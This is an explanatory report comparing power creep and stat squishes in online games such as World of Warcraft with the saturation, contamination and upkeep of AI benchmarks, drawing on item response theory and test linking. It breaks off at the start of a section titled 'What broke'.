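# Power creep in online games and the saturation of AI benchmarks

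## What power creep and benchmark saturation are

Power creep is the steady rise in player strength as an online game adds content, which leaves older content too easy or pointless. Benchmark saturation occurs when the best AI models all score near the top of a test, so their scores no longer show which model is better. In both cases, the challenge stays fixed while the players or models facing it get stronger.

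Game designers have dealt with power creep for decades and have tried many remedies. Nobody seems to have published a study that compares it directly with benchmark saturation, so any lesson drawn from games for benchmarks is an inference. The evidence is also uneven, since it is mostly statistical for benchmarks but for games consists mostly of designers' accounts and play records that companies gathered to keep their customers.

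### How a level-based game works

In a massively multiplayer online role-playing game, such as EverQuest or World of Warcraft, thousands of people share one persistent world, and each controls a character. Characters earn experience points by killing monsters and finishing quests. With enough points they gain a level, which gives them more health, stronger attacks and new abilities. Gear, such as weapons and armour, makes them stronger still. Most of these games have a level cap, the highest level a character can reach at a given time. Players at the cap enter the endgame, where they progress mainly by getting better gear. Much of that gear comes from raids, which are fights that need a large, well-coordinated group.

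Every so often the studio sells an expansion, with new regions, new monsters, better gear and usually a higher level cap. Blizzard Entertainment raised the cap in World of Warcraft from 60 to 70 with The Burning Crusade in January 2007. Three expansions between 2014 and 2018 each raised it by ten levels, from 90 to 120. The earliest games had no such expansions. MUD1, the ancestor of the text-based multiplayer games called MUDs, had an ending. In *Free to Leave*, its co-creator Richard Bartle (2013) recalled that players who reached the cap could carry on as administrators, and that most drifted away afterwards.

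### Mudflation

The fullest early account of power creep is a blog post that Raph Koster, a designer of Ultima Online and Star Wars Galaxies, wrote the week The Burning Crusade came out. Koster used the older word mudflation, from "MUD" and "inflation", for the falling value of gear, currency and achievements as power accumulates. He wrote that every level-based game suffers from it all the time, and that raising the level cap makes it worse. Readers had asked him for studies, and he had none to link to, though he called the phenomenon well understood in the industry.

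Koster describes several symptoms. Characters become stronger than those of the same level used to be, because they can get better gear and abilities. A single player can kill monsters that once took a group. Players level up faster, partly because they have played the early game before. Money buys less overall, and gear that players used to prize loses its worth. One reader replied that, after about ten quests on release night, ordinary quest rewards had replaced three or four pieces of "epic" gear, a prized grade. Old zones empty as most players move to places that suit the new typical level. Koster called this "hollow world" syndrome.

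Better gear is only part of the cause, because players also learn. *Database deflation* (Koster, 1999), a set of posts, describes a vampire that Koster had once put in a MUD. It locked the door behind anyone who entered, blinded them, summoned helpers and attacked with a full set of spells. At first it took ten carefully coordinated people to kill it. Later, single players killed it routinely because people had worked out the tactics, even though the game's staff had strengthened the vampire and weakened the players in the meantime. This is one designer's recollection, without any counts, but it illustrates that "power" can refer to either the strength of the character or the knowledge of the person playing it.

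Some people defended mudflation. Engadget's *The coming of mudflation* (2007) argued that it benefits most players, since the minimum rises along with the maximum. A blogger writing as Abalieno went further, calling it the solution because making old content useless gives players new goals. Koster, in *More on 'flation and the future*, accepted a good deal of this, noting that veterans enjoy going back to crush a dragon that once nearly beat them. But he thought mudflation had real drawbacks, especially for new players, who start with the same few coins as before even though coins now buy less, and who find fewer people at their own level to befriend.

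### Nine remedies

Koster's 2007 post lists nine ways to slow mudflation. Some weaken characters or limit how much strength they can gain, and the others change the content or the goals. Koster did not divide them this way, but the division matters for benchmarks because an evaluator has little control over a model's strength.

| Remedy | How it works | What it changes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Remove value from the world | Gear decays, or the studio deletes gear, purges characters or wipes the whole player database | Player |
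| Tune the economic drains | The studio raises costs to match the money flowing in | Player |
| Never add stronger attacks | Levels keep rising, but real power does not | Player |
| Restrict trade | "Soulbinding" ties gear to its owner, so strong players cannot hand it down | Player |
| Put level limits on gear | Characters have to abandon gear as they level | Player |
| Offer "remort" | An advanced character starts over and plays the low levels again | Player |
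| Leave the level cap alone | Expansions add other paths of advancement and richer content | Content and goals |
| Reward players with looks | A player redesigns a sword instead of winning a stronger one | Goals |
| Change the endgame | Politics, economics or combat between players takes over | Content and goals |

Two of these remedies could go in either group. Koster listed cosmetic rewards among the ways to stop players from improving, because they draw attention away from power. Leaving the cap alone also restrains the player as well as widening the game. He thought it was probably the biggest single brake available, and noted that many long-lived MUDs had never raised their caps. Many games also used to wipe the player database every few months because mudflation had got so bad. Most of the remedies have drawbacks. Tuning the drains often means punishing costs for players, and a new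 kind of endgame can drive away people who liked the old one.

The list leaves out making the old monsters tougher, and it also leaves out the squish, in which a studio compresses all of a game's numbers to smaller values. Koster had dealt with tougher monsters in the 1999 posts. As a game grows, more old content needs revising, and at some point the staff get more for their effort by building new, harder monsters. Those need better rewards, the rewards filter down to everyone else, and the previously hard areas get easier again.

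None of the nine is a cure. Koster thought mudflation was inherent in any game built on rising levels and unlimited inflows of gear and money, and said studios were fighting "a rearguard action, expecting to lose".

### How a benchmark works, and how it saturates

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks or questions, called items, with a scoring rule, which people use to compare AI models. SWE-bench Verified, a typical benchmark, tests programming with items from 12 open-source Python projects. For each item, the model gets a user's description of a problem and the code from before it was fixed, and has to write the fix. Automatic tests, which the model never sees, then check that the fix passes the tests the old code failed and still passes those it passed. According to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), the company had engineers check 1,699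 items from an earlier version, with three engineers per item, and kept 500. A model's score is the share of those 500 that it solves.

Other benchmarks are more like written exams. Artificial Analysis' *Humanity's Last Exam* page describes multiple-choice and short-answer questions written by subject experts, each with a known answer that is easy to verify but hard to look up quickly.

*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) defines a benchmark as saturated when the top models' scores are so close that the differences could be noise, and are approaching the highest level the benchmark allows in practice. This is stricter than the loose use of "saturated" for any benchmark with high scores. The paper also turns the closeness of the top scores into a numerical index. A saturated benchmark loses discriminative power, the ability to distinguish stronger systems from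 weaker ones. A benchmark is not necessarily saturated when models match human performance, since models can pass the human score and still differ measurably from one another.

Akhtar and colleagues call a benchmark stagnated if the top models tie far below the ceiling, for example if five models all score about 30%. The models may share a weakness, or the test may be too noisy or too insensitive to distinguish them. A stagnated benchmark can become useful again when a new kind of model arrives, as happened with some older tests when models began to reason at length or use tools.

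In practice the two are hard to tell apart, because the real ceiling is rarely known. The best score on SWE-bench Verified rose only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, which could have meant that the models were improving more slowly. OpenAI then audited 138 items that one of its models had failed to solve consistently, and found material flaws in at least 59.4% of them (about 82 items, or 16% of the benchmark). In many cases a correct fix would fail because the tests required some detail, such as a particular function name, that the problem description never mentioned. If nobody could fairly be expected to pass the flawed items, the real ceiling was near 84%, and the best model was about three points below it. This estimate is rough, and not all the flawed items were impossible. GPT-5.2 solved 31 that OpenAI had judged almost impossible, and in at least one case its written reasoning included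 the missing detail, recalled from the project's later release notes.

### Contamination

Contamination is the presence of test items, or close copies of them, in a model's training data. OpenAI compares it to giving students the problems and solutions before an exam. They may not memorise every answer, but they will do better than students who never saw them. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) lists several ways this happens: through the benchmark's own files, through blog posts and solution write-ups, through practice data that resembles the test, and through deliberate inclusion by developers who want a higher score. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) points out that even without bad faith, researchers keep the techniques that do well on a popular benchmark, which over time has much the same effect as a leak.

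Keeping a test secret prevents only some contamination. *Benchmark Contamination* (Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato, 2026) uses a broader definition of contamination than the one above, covering any route by which information about the answer reaches the model other than the ability the test is meant to measure. Secrecy keeps the test item out of the training data, but it does not help if the model has read the document the item was based on, if the answer has since become well known, if the model has seen thousands of puzzles built to the same pattern, or if it finds the answer during the test.

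Models that can search the web sometimes find benchmark answers online. In *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested these models on medical questions. A search could turn up answers to nearly a quarter of the questions in MedMCQA, an older set that exam-preparation sites have widely copied. The effect on scores was smaller, with estimated inflation of up to 4%, on the biology and chemistry questions of Humanity's Last Exam.

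### Where the two problems match

The player corresponds to the model, the game's content to the test items, and the studio to whoever maintains the benchmark. Benchmarks that developers stop reporting correspond to the empty zones. Several leading models score above 90 on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, and *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) notes that the developers of GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5 no longer report a score on it. They may have reasons other than saturation, such as cost. The Indian models in that comparison get some of their strongest results on MMLU. A benchmark that is useless for the strongest models can still be good for weaker ones, just as an old zone still suits a new character.

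A published walkthrough, a step-by-step guide that one player writes for others, corresponds to contamination. Reading it beforehand is like training on the answers, and keeping it open during the fight is like searching for them mid-test. The match is looser here, because a player who has learned the vampire's tricks from a guide can still kill the vampire, so the studio has little reason to mind. Contamination is a serious problem for an evaluator, because a correct answer from memory looks the same as one from reasoning.

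### Where they differ

A studio grants its players their power through the levels and gear recorded in its database, which it can lower, let decay or delete. It cannot delete what the players know, as the vampire example showed. An evaluator has no such control over a model's ability, which comes from its developer's training, and weakening the model to keep an old test useful would defeat the purpose of testing it.

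The evaluator does control the test and its conditions: which tools the model may use, how long it may work, how many attempts it gets, and how many tokens (the small chunks of text that models read and write) it may use. These make a large difference. Wang and colleagues cite xAI's model Grok 4, which scored 25.4% on Humanity's Last Exam without web search and 38.6% with it. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) at the UK's AI Security Institute let models resubmit answers and use between 5 and 30 million tokens per attempt on five benchmarks, at least ten times the usual limit and sometimes far more. Scores on several of the benchmarks kept rising well past the usual limit, and newer models generally reached higher scores when the limit was high.

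An evaluator could lower saturated scores by removing the search tool or cutting the budget, which is about as close as evaluation gets to a level limit on gear. But the model is as capable as before, and a failure may only mean that it ran out of budget. McFadyen and colleagues liken a tight budget to testing a human expert under severe time pressure. A restricted test can still compare models fairly if they all face the same limits, but it measures only performance under those limits and could mislead anyone who wants to know what a model can do at its best. Readers often can't judge whether a score is misleading in this way, because only 13% of the documents in Angulo and colleagues' audit reported the budget.

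Studios and evaluators also want different things. The economist David Friedman writes in *Time Inconsistency in MMORGs or The Case Against the Burning Crusade* that Blizzard wants its game to be more fun so that more people will pay more to play it. A remedy works for a studio if players stay, whereas an evaluator wants an accurate measurement. OpenAI says in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* that it uses such results in decisions about safety and model releases. Some of Koster's remedies therefore look much worse for an evaluator. Levels that rise without adding power may keep a player happy for years, but a benchmark score that rose without any gain in ability would be wrong.

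An evaluator can also let a test end. In *Are AI benchmarks doomed?*, an Epoch AI podcast, Greg Burnham, who runs the research group's benchmarking team, argued that even a benchmark that models saturate on the day of its release is worth having, because it shows something they can now do. A studio that depends on subscriptions has more reason to worry when players finish everything, given what Bartle saw such players do next.

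## Theory: why fixed challenges stop measuring

A test measures ability only through questions whose outcome is uncertain. If everyone is sure to answer a question correctly, their answers do not show who is better. Item response theory quantifies this with statistical models that place test-takers' ability and questions' difficulty on the same scale. Psychometricians developed it for exams in the 1950s, and AI researchers now apply it to language models.

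### The two-parameter model

The version that matters most here gives the chance P that a test-taker answers an item correctly:

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

The test-taker's ability is θ (theta), and the item's difficulty is b. The item's discrimination, a, sets how steeply the chance of success, P, rises with ability. When ability equals difficulty, P is one half.

Researchers can't observe these quantities directly, so they record which models got which items right and find the values that best fit those results. *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (Hofmann, Heineman et al., 2025) did this with the results of 102 language models on six public benchmarks.

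A simpler version, the Rasch model, gives every item the same discrimination. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) compared the versions on eight benchmarks, counting a safe response as a correct answer. Discrimination varied about tenfold within each benchmark, and statistical tests rejected the Rasch model on all eight. Extra parameters for lucky guesses and careless slips helped little, so two parameters seem about right.

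### How much one item reveals

One item provides a²P(1 − P) units of information about a test-taker's ability. Information from separate items adds up, and the standard error of the ability estimate is roughly one divided by the square root of the total. The table shows the results for items with a = 1 and b = 0. Its last column gives the number of such items needed for a standard error of 0.2.

| Ability θ | Chance of a correct answer | Information per item | Items needed |
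| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 50% | 0.25 | 100 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.197 | 127 |
| 3 | 95% | 0.045 | 553 |
| 4 | 98% | 0.018 | 1,415 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 0.0066 | 3,760 |

Measuring the test-taker at ability 5 as precisely as the one at ability 0 takes about 38 times as many items, because the stronger test-taker so rarely makes mistakes. Suppose two systems at abilities 0 and 1 each answer 500 of these items. On average they get 250 and 366 right, a gap far too large for luck. Two systems at abilities 4 and 5 differ in ability by the same amount, but they get about 491 and 497 right. Luck alone typically moves that gap by three or four items, so one run will often fail to show which system is better.

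Items that are far too hard fail in the same way. P(1 − P) is the same whether P is 0.993 or 0.007, so an item of difficulty 10 gives as little information about a system at ability 5 as an item of difficulty 0. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of each failure. OpenAI's early models GPT and GPT-2 would both score 0% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, though GPT-2 was much more capable. Its later models o1 and o3 would probably both get nearly everything right on WinoGrande, an easy test of common sense.

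Multiple choice makes very hard items even less informative. With four options, someone who knows nothing still gets about a quarter of the answers right, and these lucky answers obscure the rare ones that reflect ability. If the formula includes a 25% guessing floor, an item five units too hard has an information value of about 0.00013, a fiftieth of its value without guessing.

Highly discriminating items also lose information faster as ability rises above their level. An item with a = 2 yields 1.0 at its own level, four times as much as the item in the table, but three units of ability higher it yields only 0.0099, compared with 0.045 for the item in the table. So a benchmark of highly discriminating items, all of similar difficulty, should measure very well for a while and then fail quickly.

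So no fixed selection of items can suit a system that keeps improving. Hofmann and colleagues simulated a training run in which a model's ability rose steadily from −7 to +7. The most informative items in HellaSwag, a test of common sense, were very easy at the start and very hard at the end. For this reason, adaptive testing picks items whose difficulty is close to each test-taker's estimated ability.

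The formula applies to games only by analogy, but the analogy is close. A monster separates stronger players from weaker ones if it beats about half of those who try it, but not if everybody kills it. Koster's vampire, for example, stopped being much of a test.

The most questionable assumption is that ability is a single number. Ho and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.5, from the AI company Anthropic, did better on SWE-bench Verified than its overall ability predicted, while several Claude models did worse than predicted on GeoBench, a benchmark that goes beyond text. *Diagnosing Model–Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* (2026) accounts for such differences by placing models and items in a shared space, where the distance between a model and an item affects the chance of a correct answer. However, Hofmann and colleagues found that estimating a separate single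 ability for each benchmark worked better than using statistical models with several abilities or a single ability across all six of their benchmarks. The assumption seems acceptable within one benchmark but less so across many.

### A benchmark that wears out

Item response theory describes a test at one moment. Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, model what happens to it over time and what it costs to maintain. They start from a score s made up of a system's true quality q, a systematic bias ξ, and random noise ε that shrinks as the benchmark's validity B grows:

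s = q + ξ + ε/B

A test's validity is the sum of its items' contributions. Each item contributes its weight, multiplied by how close its difficulty is to the frontier (the ability of the best current models) and by one minus its exposure. Exposure runs from 0 to 1 and increases with contamination or with developers tuning their models to the test's format. An unseen item at the frontier counts in full. An item counts for little if it is far too easy, far too hard or thoroughly exposed.

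As models improve, the frontier moves away from a benchmark's existing items, and the benchmark loses a fraction of its validity in each period. The fraction is larger when models are more capable or the items are more exposed. The benchmark regains some validity if its maintainer invests in new items, can get experts to write them, and runs an institution accountable to outsiders.

The closeness part of this model is well supported. Esposito and Zhang assume only that an item's value peaks when its difficulty matches the frontier, and P(1 − P) does peak there. With P(1 − P) in their model, a few items can supply most of a benchmark's information. If a benchmark has 90 items of difficulty 0 and ten of difficulty 5, all with a = 1, the ten hard items supply about four-fifths of the information for a system at ability 5. The idea that an item loses a fixed fraction of its value also fits reasonably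 well, because once a system's ability is well above an item's difficulty, each further unit of ability removes about 60% of the item's remaining information.

Exposure is harder to justify as a simple multiplier. If only one of two developers has trained on a hard item, the item may separate their models very clearly, but the gap would reflect which model was trained on the answer. The bias term ξ can represent this, but raising B reduces only the noise, not the bias. A maintainer could therefore keep adding well-chosen hard items and still rank the models wrongly.

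### Do harder items cost ever more?

The most pessimistic conclusion of Esposito and Zhang's model is that upkeep would grow more expensive at an accelerating rate as AI models improve. This depends on their assumption that the cost of writing an item is convex in its difficulty, meaning that each further step in difficulty costs more than the last. Since useful items must be near the frontier, benchmark makers would have to write ever harder ones. Private benchmark makers would also spend too little on upkeep, because most of the benefit goes to other people.

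Their reason for convexity, which they do not derive from anything more basic, is that few people combine deep expertise in a field, knowledge of how AI models fail, and skill at writing tests. Hiring ten thousand less expert writers instead of a hundred such people would mostly produce more easy or medium-difficulty items.

Their evidence is wage data from more than 1,000 professionals in law, medicine, engineering and finance who did AI training and evaluation tasks through micro1, a company that recruits experts for such work. The professionals earned more per hour on these tasks than in their main jobs. This premium was about 28 percentage points higher on the hardest quarter of tasks than on the easiest, after controls for field, credentials and experience.

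This shows that pay rises with difficulty, but comparing the top and bottom quarters cannot show whether the rise gets steeper (convexity). The rise is also modest. If the easiest tasks carry no premium, the hardest cost roughly 28% more per hour. The tasks also may not have been benchmark items, and Esposito and Zhang list the relation between evaluators' credentials and item difficulty as an open question.

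The source of the data also calls for some caution. micro1 gains if customers believe that evaluation needs scarce human experts, and its page for Esposito and Zhang's paper lists Esposito as the company's chief economist. micro1's founder and chief executive, Ali Ansari, wrote a companion paper with Esposito and colleagues. *No Last Mile* (Ansari, Esposito and colleagues, 2026) argues that AI will continue to need structured human work of this kind, while others see that work as a temporary bridge to full automation. The detailed wage study was still in preparation when *The Benchmark Ceiling* came out.

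The shape of a cost curve also depends on how difficulty is measured. A curve that bends upwards on one scale can be straight on another. If difficulty means the hours an expert needs to write an item, and experts charge a flat hourly rate, cost is a straight line by definition. *The Benchmark Ceiling* does not specify a scale, and Moses (2025), in *Scaling, Equating, and Linking*, a standard reference chapter on educational testing, notes how hard it is to establish that equal steps on a test scale represent equal amounts of what the test measures.

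One comparison of question difficulty with human effort shows no sign that effort rises faster as questions get harder. *FrontierFinance* (2026) used about 77,000 pairwise judgments to score the difficulty of questions for finance agents, then compared the scores with the time experts took to solve 27 questions. The median times were 20, 40, 45 and 60 minutes from the easiest quarter to the hardest, so the largest increase was between the first two quarters. But the sample is small, and solving times don't measure the effort of writing questions.

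The weaker claim, that harder items take more resources to produce, has better support. In *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension*, Marro, Yu and colleagues (2026) say mathematics benchmarks went from school arithmetic through competition problems to research-level questions in about five years. They say each generation needed rarer expertise to write and more effort to check. According to *EternalMath* (2026), Humanity's Last Exam took nearly 1,000 experts and a prize pool of $500,000.

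Checking items for errors is a large part of the work of making a benchmark. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* page reports that an update in June 2026 addressed errors in 42% of FrontierMath's problems. A typical problem takes a specialist several hours to solve. Experts who reviewed a 50-item benchmark in condensed matter physics for *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) found errors in 30 items and could repair 29 of them. Esposito and Zhang also conclude that maintainers should publish their procedures but keep live items secret. In their model, showing the items only does harm. In practice, showing them also lets outside readers find wrong answer keys.

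The strongest evidence that benchmark costs need not keep rising comes from automatically generated questions. *EternalMath* turns published theorems into questions automatically and checks the answers by running code, so people only audit. Marro and colleagues had eight language models write 352 mathematics questions and criticise one another's answers, with human experts settling disputes. The project took about $3,300 in model fees and 90 hours of expert time, or roughly $9 and 15 minutes per question. Models that answered well also tended to write questions that other models failed (a rank correlation of 0.69), so there may be more capable question writers as models improve. However, cheap questions do not necessarily separate the strongest models, and the top four in this experiment clustered together.

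Epoch AI also uses open research problems whose solutions a computer can check, so nobody has to know the answer in advance. However, the maintainer has little control over how hard these problems are, and if every system fails a problem, it doesn't distinguish between them.

The evidence suggests that human-written items have become more expensive as they have become harder. It does not show that their cost must rise at an increasing rate, and a new way of making items can lower the cost at every level of difficulty.

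### Linking one test to the next

Even if new items cost little to produce, a maintainer has to connect the new scores to the old ones. Suppose last year's models averaged 80% on one test and this year's average 60% on a harder one. The models may have improved a great deal, or hardly at all. Linking places scores from different tests on one scale. Moses explains that this requires either the same or equivalent test-takers to take both tests, or different groups to answer a shared set of items called an anchor. The anchor should resemble the whole test, and the traditional advice is to use at least 20 items or 20% of the test.

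The mathematics shows why two tests need a shared element. Ho and colleagues point out that the predicted scores stay the same if you add the same number to every ability and difficulty, or if you divide them all by some factor and multiply every discrimination by it. (A squish in a game is similar, at least on paper, because the numbers shrink but the same side wins each fight.) When researchers analyse two tests separately, each test therefore has its own zero and unit. If two anchor items come out at 0 and 1 on the old scale but at −2 and −1 on the new one, adding 2 to everything on the new scale aligns the two scales.

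This works only if the shared items are informative for both groups. Suppose the old models have ability 0, the new models have ability 10, and all 20 anchor items have difficulty 5. An old model will most likely get every anchor item wrong, and a new one will most likely get every item right. The results would look the same if the new models had ability 20 or 50, so they show which group is better but almost nothing about the size of the gap. Using only old, easy items as anchors causes much the same problem, because they put a lower limit on the new models' ability but no upper one.

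Shared test-takers are easier to arrange for AI than for people. Moses lists fatigue, learning and test order among the obstacles to giving one group both tests. As long as a model remains available, an evaluator can usually run it on both without these problems, though GPT-2 would still score zero on FrontierMath.

Ho and colleagues ran into a milder form of this problem when they linked 38 benchmarks through shared models to build a common scale. They left out models with scores on three or fewer benchmarks, because those models would do little to link the benchmarks. Few models did well on the newest benchmarks, so the difficulty estimates for those benchmarks were very uncertain and probably too high.

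Bridging the gap requires models or items for which both success and failure are common. A maintainer should therefore link a new benchmark to the old one before the old one saturates, while some models still score in the middle range on both. Error also accumulates over long chains of links. If four links each have an independent standard error of 0.1, the whole chain has a standard error of 0.2.

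A link is also weaker than an equating, which makes scores from two versions of an exam interchangeable. For equating, Moses requires, among other things, that both versions measure the same thing under the same conditions and with equally high reliability. School arithmetic and research mathematics are quite different, and benchmark scores often come from runs with different tools and budgets.

### Four criteria for a remedy

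Hofmann and colleagues judge evaluation methods by their efficiency, validity, variance and saturation. Remedies that have to work for years should also keep scores comparable over time and be hard to game. These criteria suggest four questions to ask about any technique borrowed from games.

1. Does the method separate the best systems? The gaps between their scores should be larger than chance would produce. A lower average score is not enough, since items that every system fails also lower the average.

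2. Are scores comparable over time? New scores need a link to old ones through items or models that are informative on both sides. Replacing every item at once can restore the first property and destroy this one.

3. Does it measure the ability people care about? An endless supply of generated mazes might separate models for ever and still say little about medicine or programming. Hofmann and colleagues check validity by asking whether ranks on one benchmark predict ranks on another that targets the same ability. Games offer little help here, since studios have other aims.

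4. Can people maintain it at a bearable cost without developers or models gaming it? The cost includes writing items, checking them and running the tests. Records from games bear most directly on this question, since they show how long content lasts when players are looking for shortcuts.

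## Designers' accounts: raising the level cap and shrinking the numbers

World of Warcraft is the best-documented case of a game that kept raising its level cap, because Blizzard has explained its decisions publicly for about fifteen years. By 2011 the company had raised the cap three times, from 60 to 85, and damage figures had become very large. Greg Street, then the game's lead systems designer, called the problem "Big Number Syndrome" that year in a post that the fan site Wowhead reproduces.

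### Why each step has to be large

Street argues first that a chestpiece with 51 Strength is better than one with 50 but is not an exciting reward. When upgrades are small, players also skip whole tiers of gear (a tier is the batch that arrives with a new raid) or whole levels of content, because what they already own is nearly as good. The problem is greater in expansions. If level-90 gear were barely better than level-85 gear, level-85 players would have a reasonable chance in level-90 dungeons, which Blizzard did not want.

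Each tier has to be a clear improvement on the last. One more point of Strength is a 20% increase for a character with five points but only 0.2% for a character with 500, so each increase has to be large relative to what players already have. These increases compound, so if every tier adds 15%, 20 tiers multiply power by 1.15²⁰, or about 16. If a studio instead added a fixed 15 points per tier to a starting value of 100, the total would reach only 400 after 20 tiers, but the last upgrade would add less than 4%.

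The 15% figure matches Blizzard's later practice. The game rates each piece of gear with a number called its item level. Ion Hazzikostas, who became game director after Street's time, said in a Wowhead interview that one item level is worth roughly 1% more power. Raids come in four difficulty settings, each with better gear than the one below. According to Stan's *Live Developer Q&A Roundup*, Blizzard tried different gaps between the settings and found that 15 item levels worked best for making rewards feel meaningful.

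The gap from one raid tier to the next was larger, at 25 to 30 item levels (Archimtiros, 2018, *Greek Community Q&A with Ion Hazzikostas*). Blizzard wanted groups that had beaten part of a raid on the hardest setting to find upgrades on the second-hardest setting of the next raid. Otherwise they would spend weeks learning new fights without getting better gear. At 30 item levels per tier, each tier raises power by about 35%, and 20 tiers multiply it by about 390.

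The arithmetic is sound, but the claim about what players want is harder to assess. Street told readers who thought stats did not need to grow so much that "our experience says otherwise", but he gave no figures. No version of World of Warcraft with smaller stat increases exists for comparison. Posts like this, which studios write for their own customers, are good evidence of what a studio intended and tried, but much weaker evidence of what players would have done under a different design.

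### The two remedies Street considered

The first remedy was to display the numbers differently. The game could add commas, or shorten thousands to K and millions to M, so that a fireball would hit for 6 "MEGA DAMAGE" instead of 6,000,000. The numbers would be easier to read, but they would keep growing. Computers would still handle very large numbers more slowly, and some fights were already reaching a ten-digit limit on threat, the quantity that determines whom a monster attacks.

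The second remedy was the squish. Most of the growth in stats had happened at the old level caps, where each new raid had to offer better gear than the one before. Those jumps no longer served much purpose, since few level-80 players cared how much better one level-70 raid's gear was than another's. Blizzard could flatten the old jumps and lower everything else to match, so that a character with 150,000 health might have 20,000 instead. Street said the stats on new gear would still grow exponentially from patch to patch, but from a lower starting point.

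Blizzard tested the smaller numbers internally. Each fireball took the same percentage of its target's health as before, and the staff understood the logic, but everyone agreed that it "felt off" to throw a spell for hundreds of damage after years of doing thousands. Street compared the feeling to that of an American driving in Britain, who knows that people drive on the left but still finds a right turn disorienting. He didn't say how many people tested the change or how long they played, so his account doesn't show whether the feeling wears off.

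One of the company's developers said in a Q&A on Wowhead that it had considered a squish for its 2012 expansion, Mists of Pandaria, but held off. The company carried out its first squish in 2014.

### Four squishes

Blizzard has shrunk the game's numbers four times. The figures in the table come from Blizzard's notices and fan sites that compared characters before and after each change. They illustrate the scale of each reduction but do not all measure the same thing.

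| Year and expansion | What Blizzard shrank | Before | After |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2014, Warlords of Draenor | Stats | Creature with 3,000,000 health | 200,000 |
| 2018, Battle for Azeroth | Stats and item levels | Top item level 1,000 | 265 |
| 2020, Shadowlands | Stats, item levels and character levels | Character level 120; item level 475 | Level 50; item level 130 |
| 2026, Midnight | Stats and item levels | Character with 18,305,000 health; item level 655 | 166,000; item level 102 |

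Blizzard's patch notes for the 2014 squish, copied by Blizzplanet, give the example of a fireball that used to take 450,000 of a creature's 3,000,000 health and would now take 30,000 of 200,000, which is 15% in both cases. Blizzard stresses in the notes that this is not a "nerf", the players' word for deliberate weakening.

Blizzard redrew the whole curve instead of dividing everything by 15, so that power rose in a straight line through the levelling content. Quest gear from one region had been nearly twice as powerful as gear from another region only a couple of levels below it, and the new curve removed such jumps. The ratio between a character and a monster of the same era stayed the same, but the ratios between eras shrank, which would have made old monsters harder for strong characters. Blizzard therefore let players deal extra damage to creatures from past expansions and take less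 damage from them, so that they could still clear old raids alone.

Power creep had made the numbers unreadable and the old fights trivial. The squish addressed only the numbers, and Blizzard did extra work to keep the old fights trivial because players enjoyed them that way.

The same patch also deliberately changed the game's balance. Blizzard roughly doubled players' health but raised healing by only about 50%, so a typical heal restored about three-quarters as large a share of a player's health as before. The Blizzard Watch column *Why does Battle for Azeroth need a stat squish?* (2018) recalls that players felt weaker after the 2014 squish, although their power had not changed much. This fits Street's internal test, but so many changes arrived at once that nobody can say how much of the feeling came from the smaller numbers.

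By 2017 health pools could exceed 10 million again. Blizzard Watch's *Battle for Azeroth once again squishes players' stats* (2017) reports that a priest had 16,830 health in a public demonstration of the next expansion that November. This time Blizzard compressed item levels too. *Battle for Azeroth Stat Squish and Item Level Changes* (Anshlun, 2018) lists the item levels of each expansion's best gear before and after the change. The gap between the best gear of the second and third versions of the game fell from 120 item levels to eight, or only about 8% at 1% a level. Recent high-end gear kept its usual gaps of 15 levels.

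### Why one squish was never enough

A squish lowers the numbers but doesn't change how fast they grow. Blizzard Watch's *How would you fix WoW’s intra-expansion scaling problem?* (2020) describes two of its writer's characters during Battle for Azeroth, a newly levelled one at item level 278 and a main character, a regular raider, at 476. In Anshlun's tables, a piece of armour gives 124 points of its main stat at item level 280 and 796 at 480, so that stat grew more than sixfold within one expansion.

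The 2026 squish cut the example character's health by a factor of about 110. If each expansion multiplies health by 6.4, health would return to its pre-squish level after roughly two and a half expansions. The actual intervals between squishes were two expansions, then one, then three.

Archimtiros reports that a reader suggested merging some of the four difficulty settings, which would shorten the ladder of gear and make squishes rarer. Hazzikostas declined because each setting has its own audience. He said that hundreds of thousands of people spend a whole tier playing the second-easiest setting with friends and find it satisfying. As long as each raid had to be harder and give better rewards than the last, he saw no feasible way to avoid squishes. But Blizzard had made them easier to carry out by converting every creature, ability and piece of gear from 2004 to 2018 to a system that was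 simpler to tune.

### What a higher cap does to the levels below it

Squishing the stats did not reduce the number of levels. After several cap increases, a new player starts far behind everyone else. The blog post *Where Would a Level Squish Get Us?* (2019) describes this as the downside of selling content by adding levels. The levels also lose meaning. In the early years, nearly every level brought a stronger version of some spell. Hazzikostas told Kotaku Australia that this could not continue because characters ended up with 40 to 45 abilities.

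By 2019 he was calling the climb to level 120 "kind of an empty experience", as quoted in Blizzard Watch's *Is a level squish inevitable?* (2019). The columnist added that gaining a level often made a character weaker. Monsters levelled up with the player, while each new level required more of a stat to produce the same percentage bonus, so a character going from 112 to 113 could suddenly lose 4% of its speed. The stat requirements rose so that gear from the end of one expansion wouldn't remain the best for too long. A cap increase therefore takes away some old power as well as offering new power.

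Blizzard reduced character levels on 13 October 2020, so that characters at level 120 became level 50, and the new cap was 60. According to Blizzard's *Explore the Updates Arriving with the Shadowlands Pre-Expansion Patch*, the aim was to make each level feel more meaningful while making levelling faster. The compression also erased some differences between players. In the notice's conversion table, characters at levels 76, 77, 78 and 79 all became level 29.

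The same update let veterans levelling another character choose an expansion and play through it from level 10 to 50, with its monsters scaling to their level. This made the old content a reasonable challenge again for characters still levelling, which the squish alone would not have done.

### What broke

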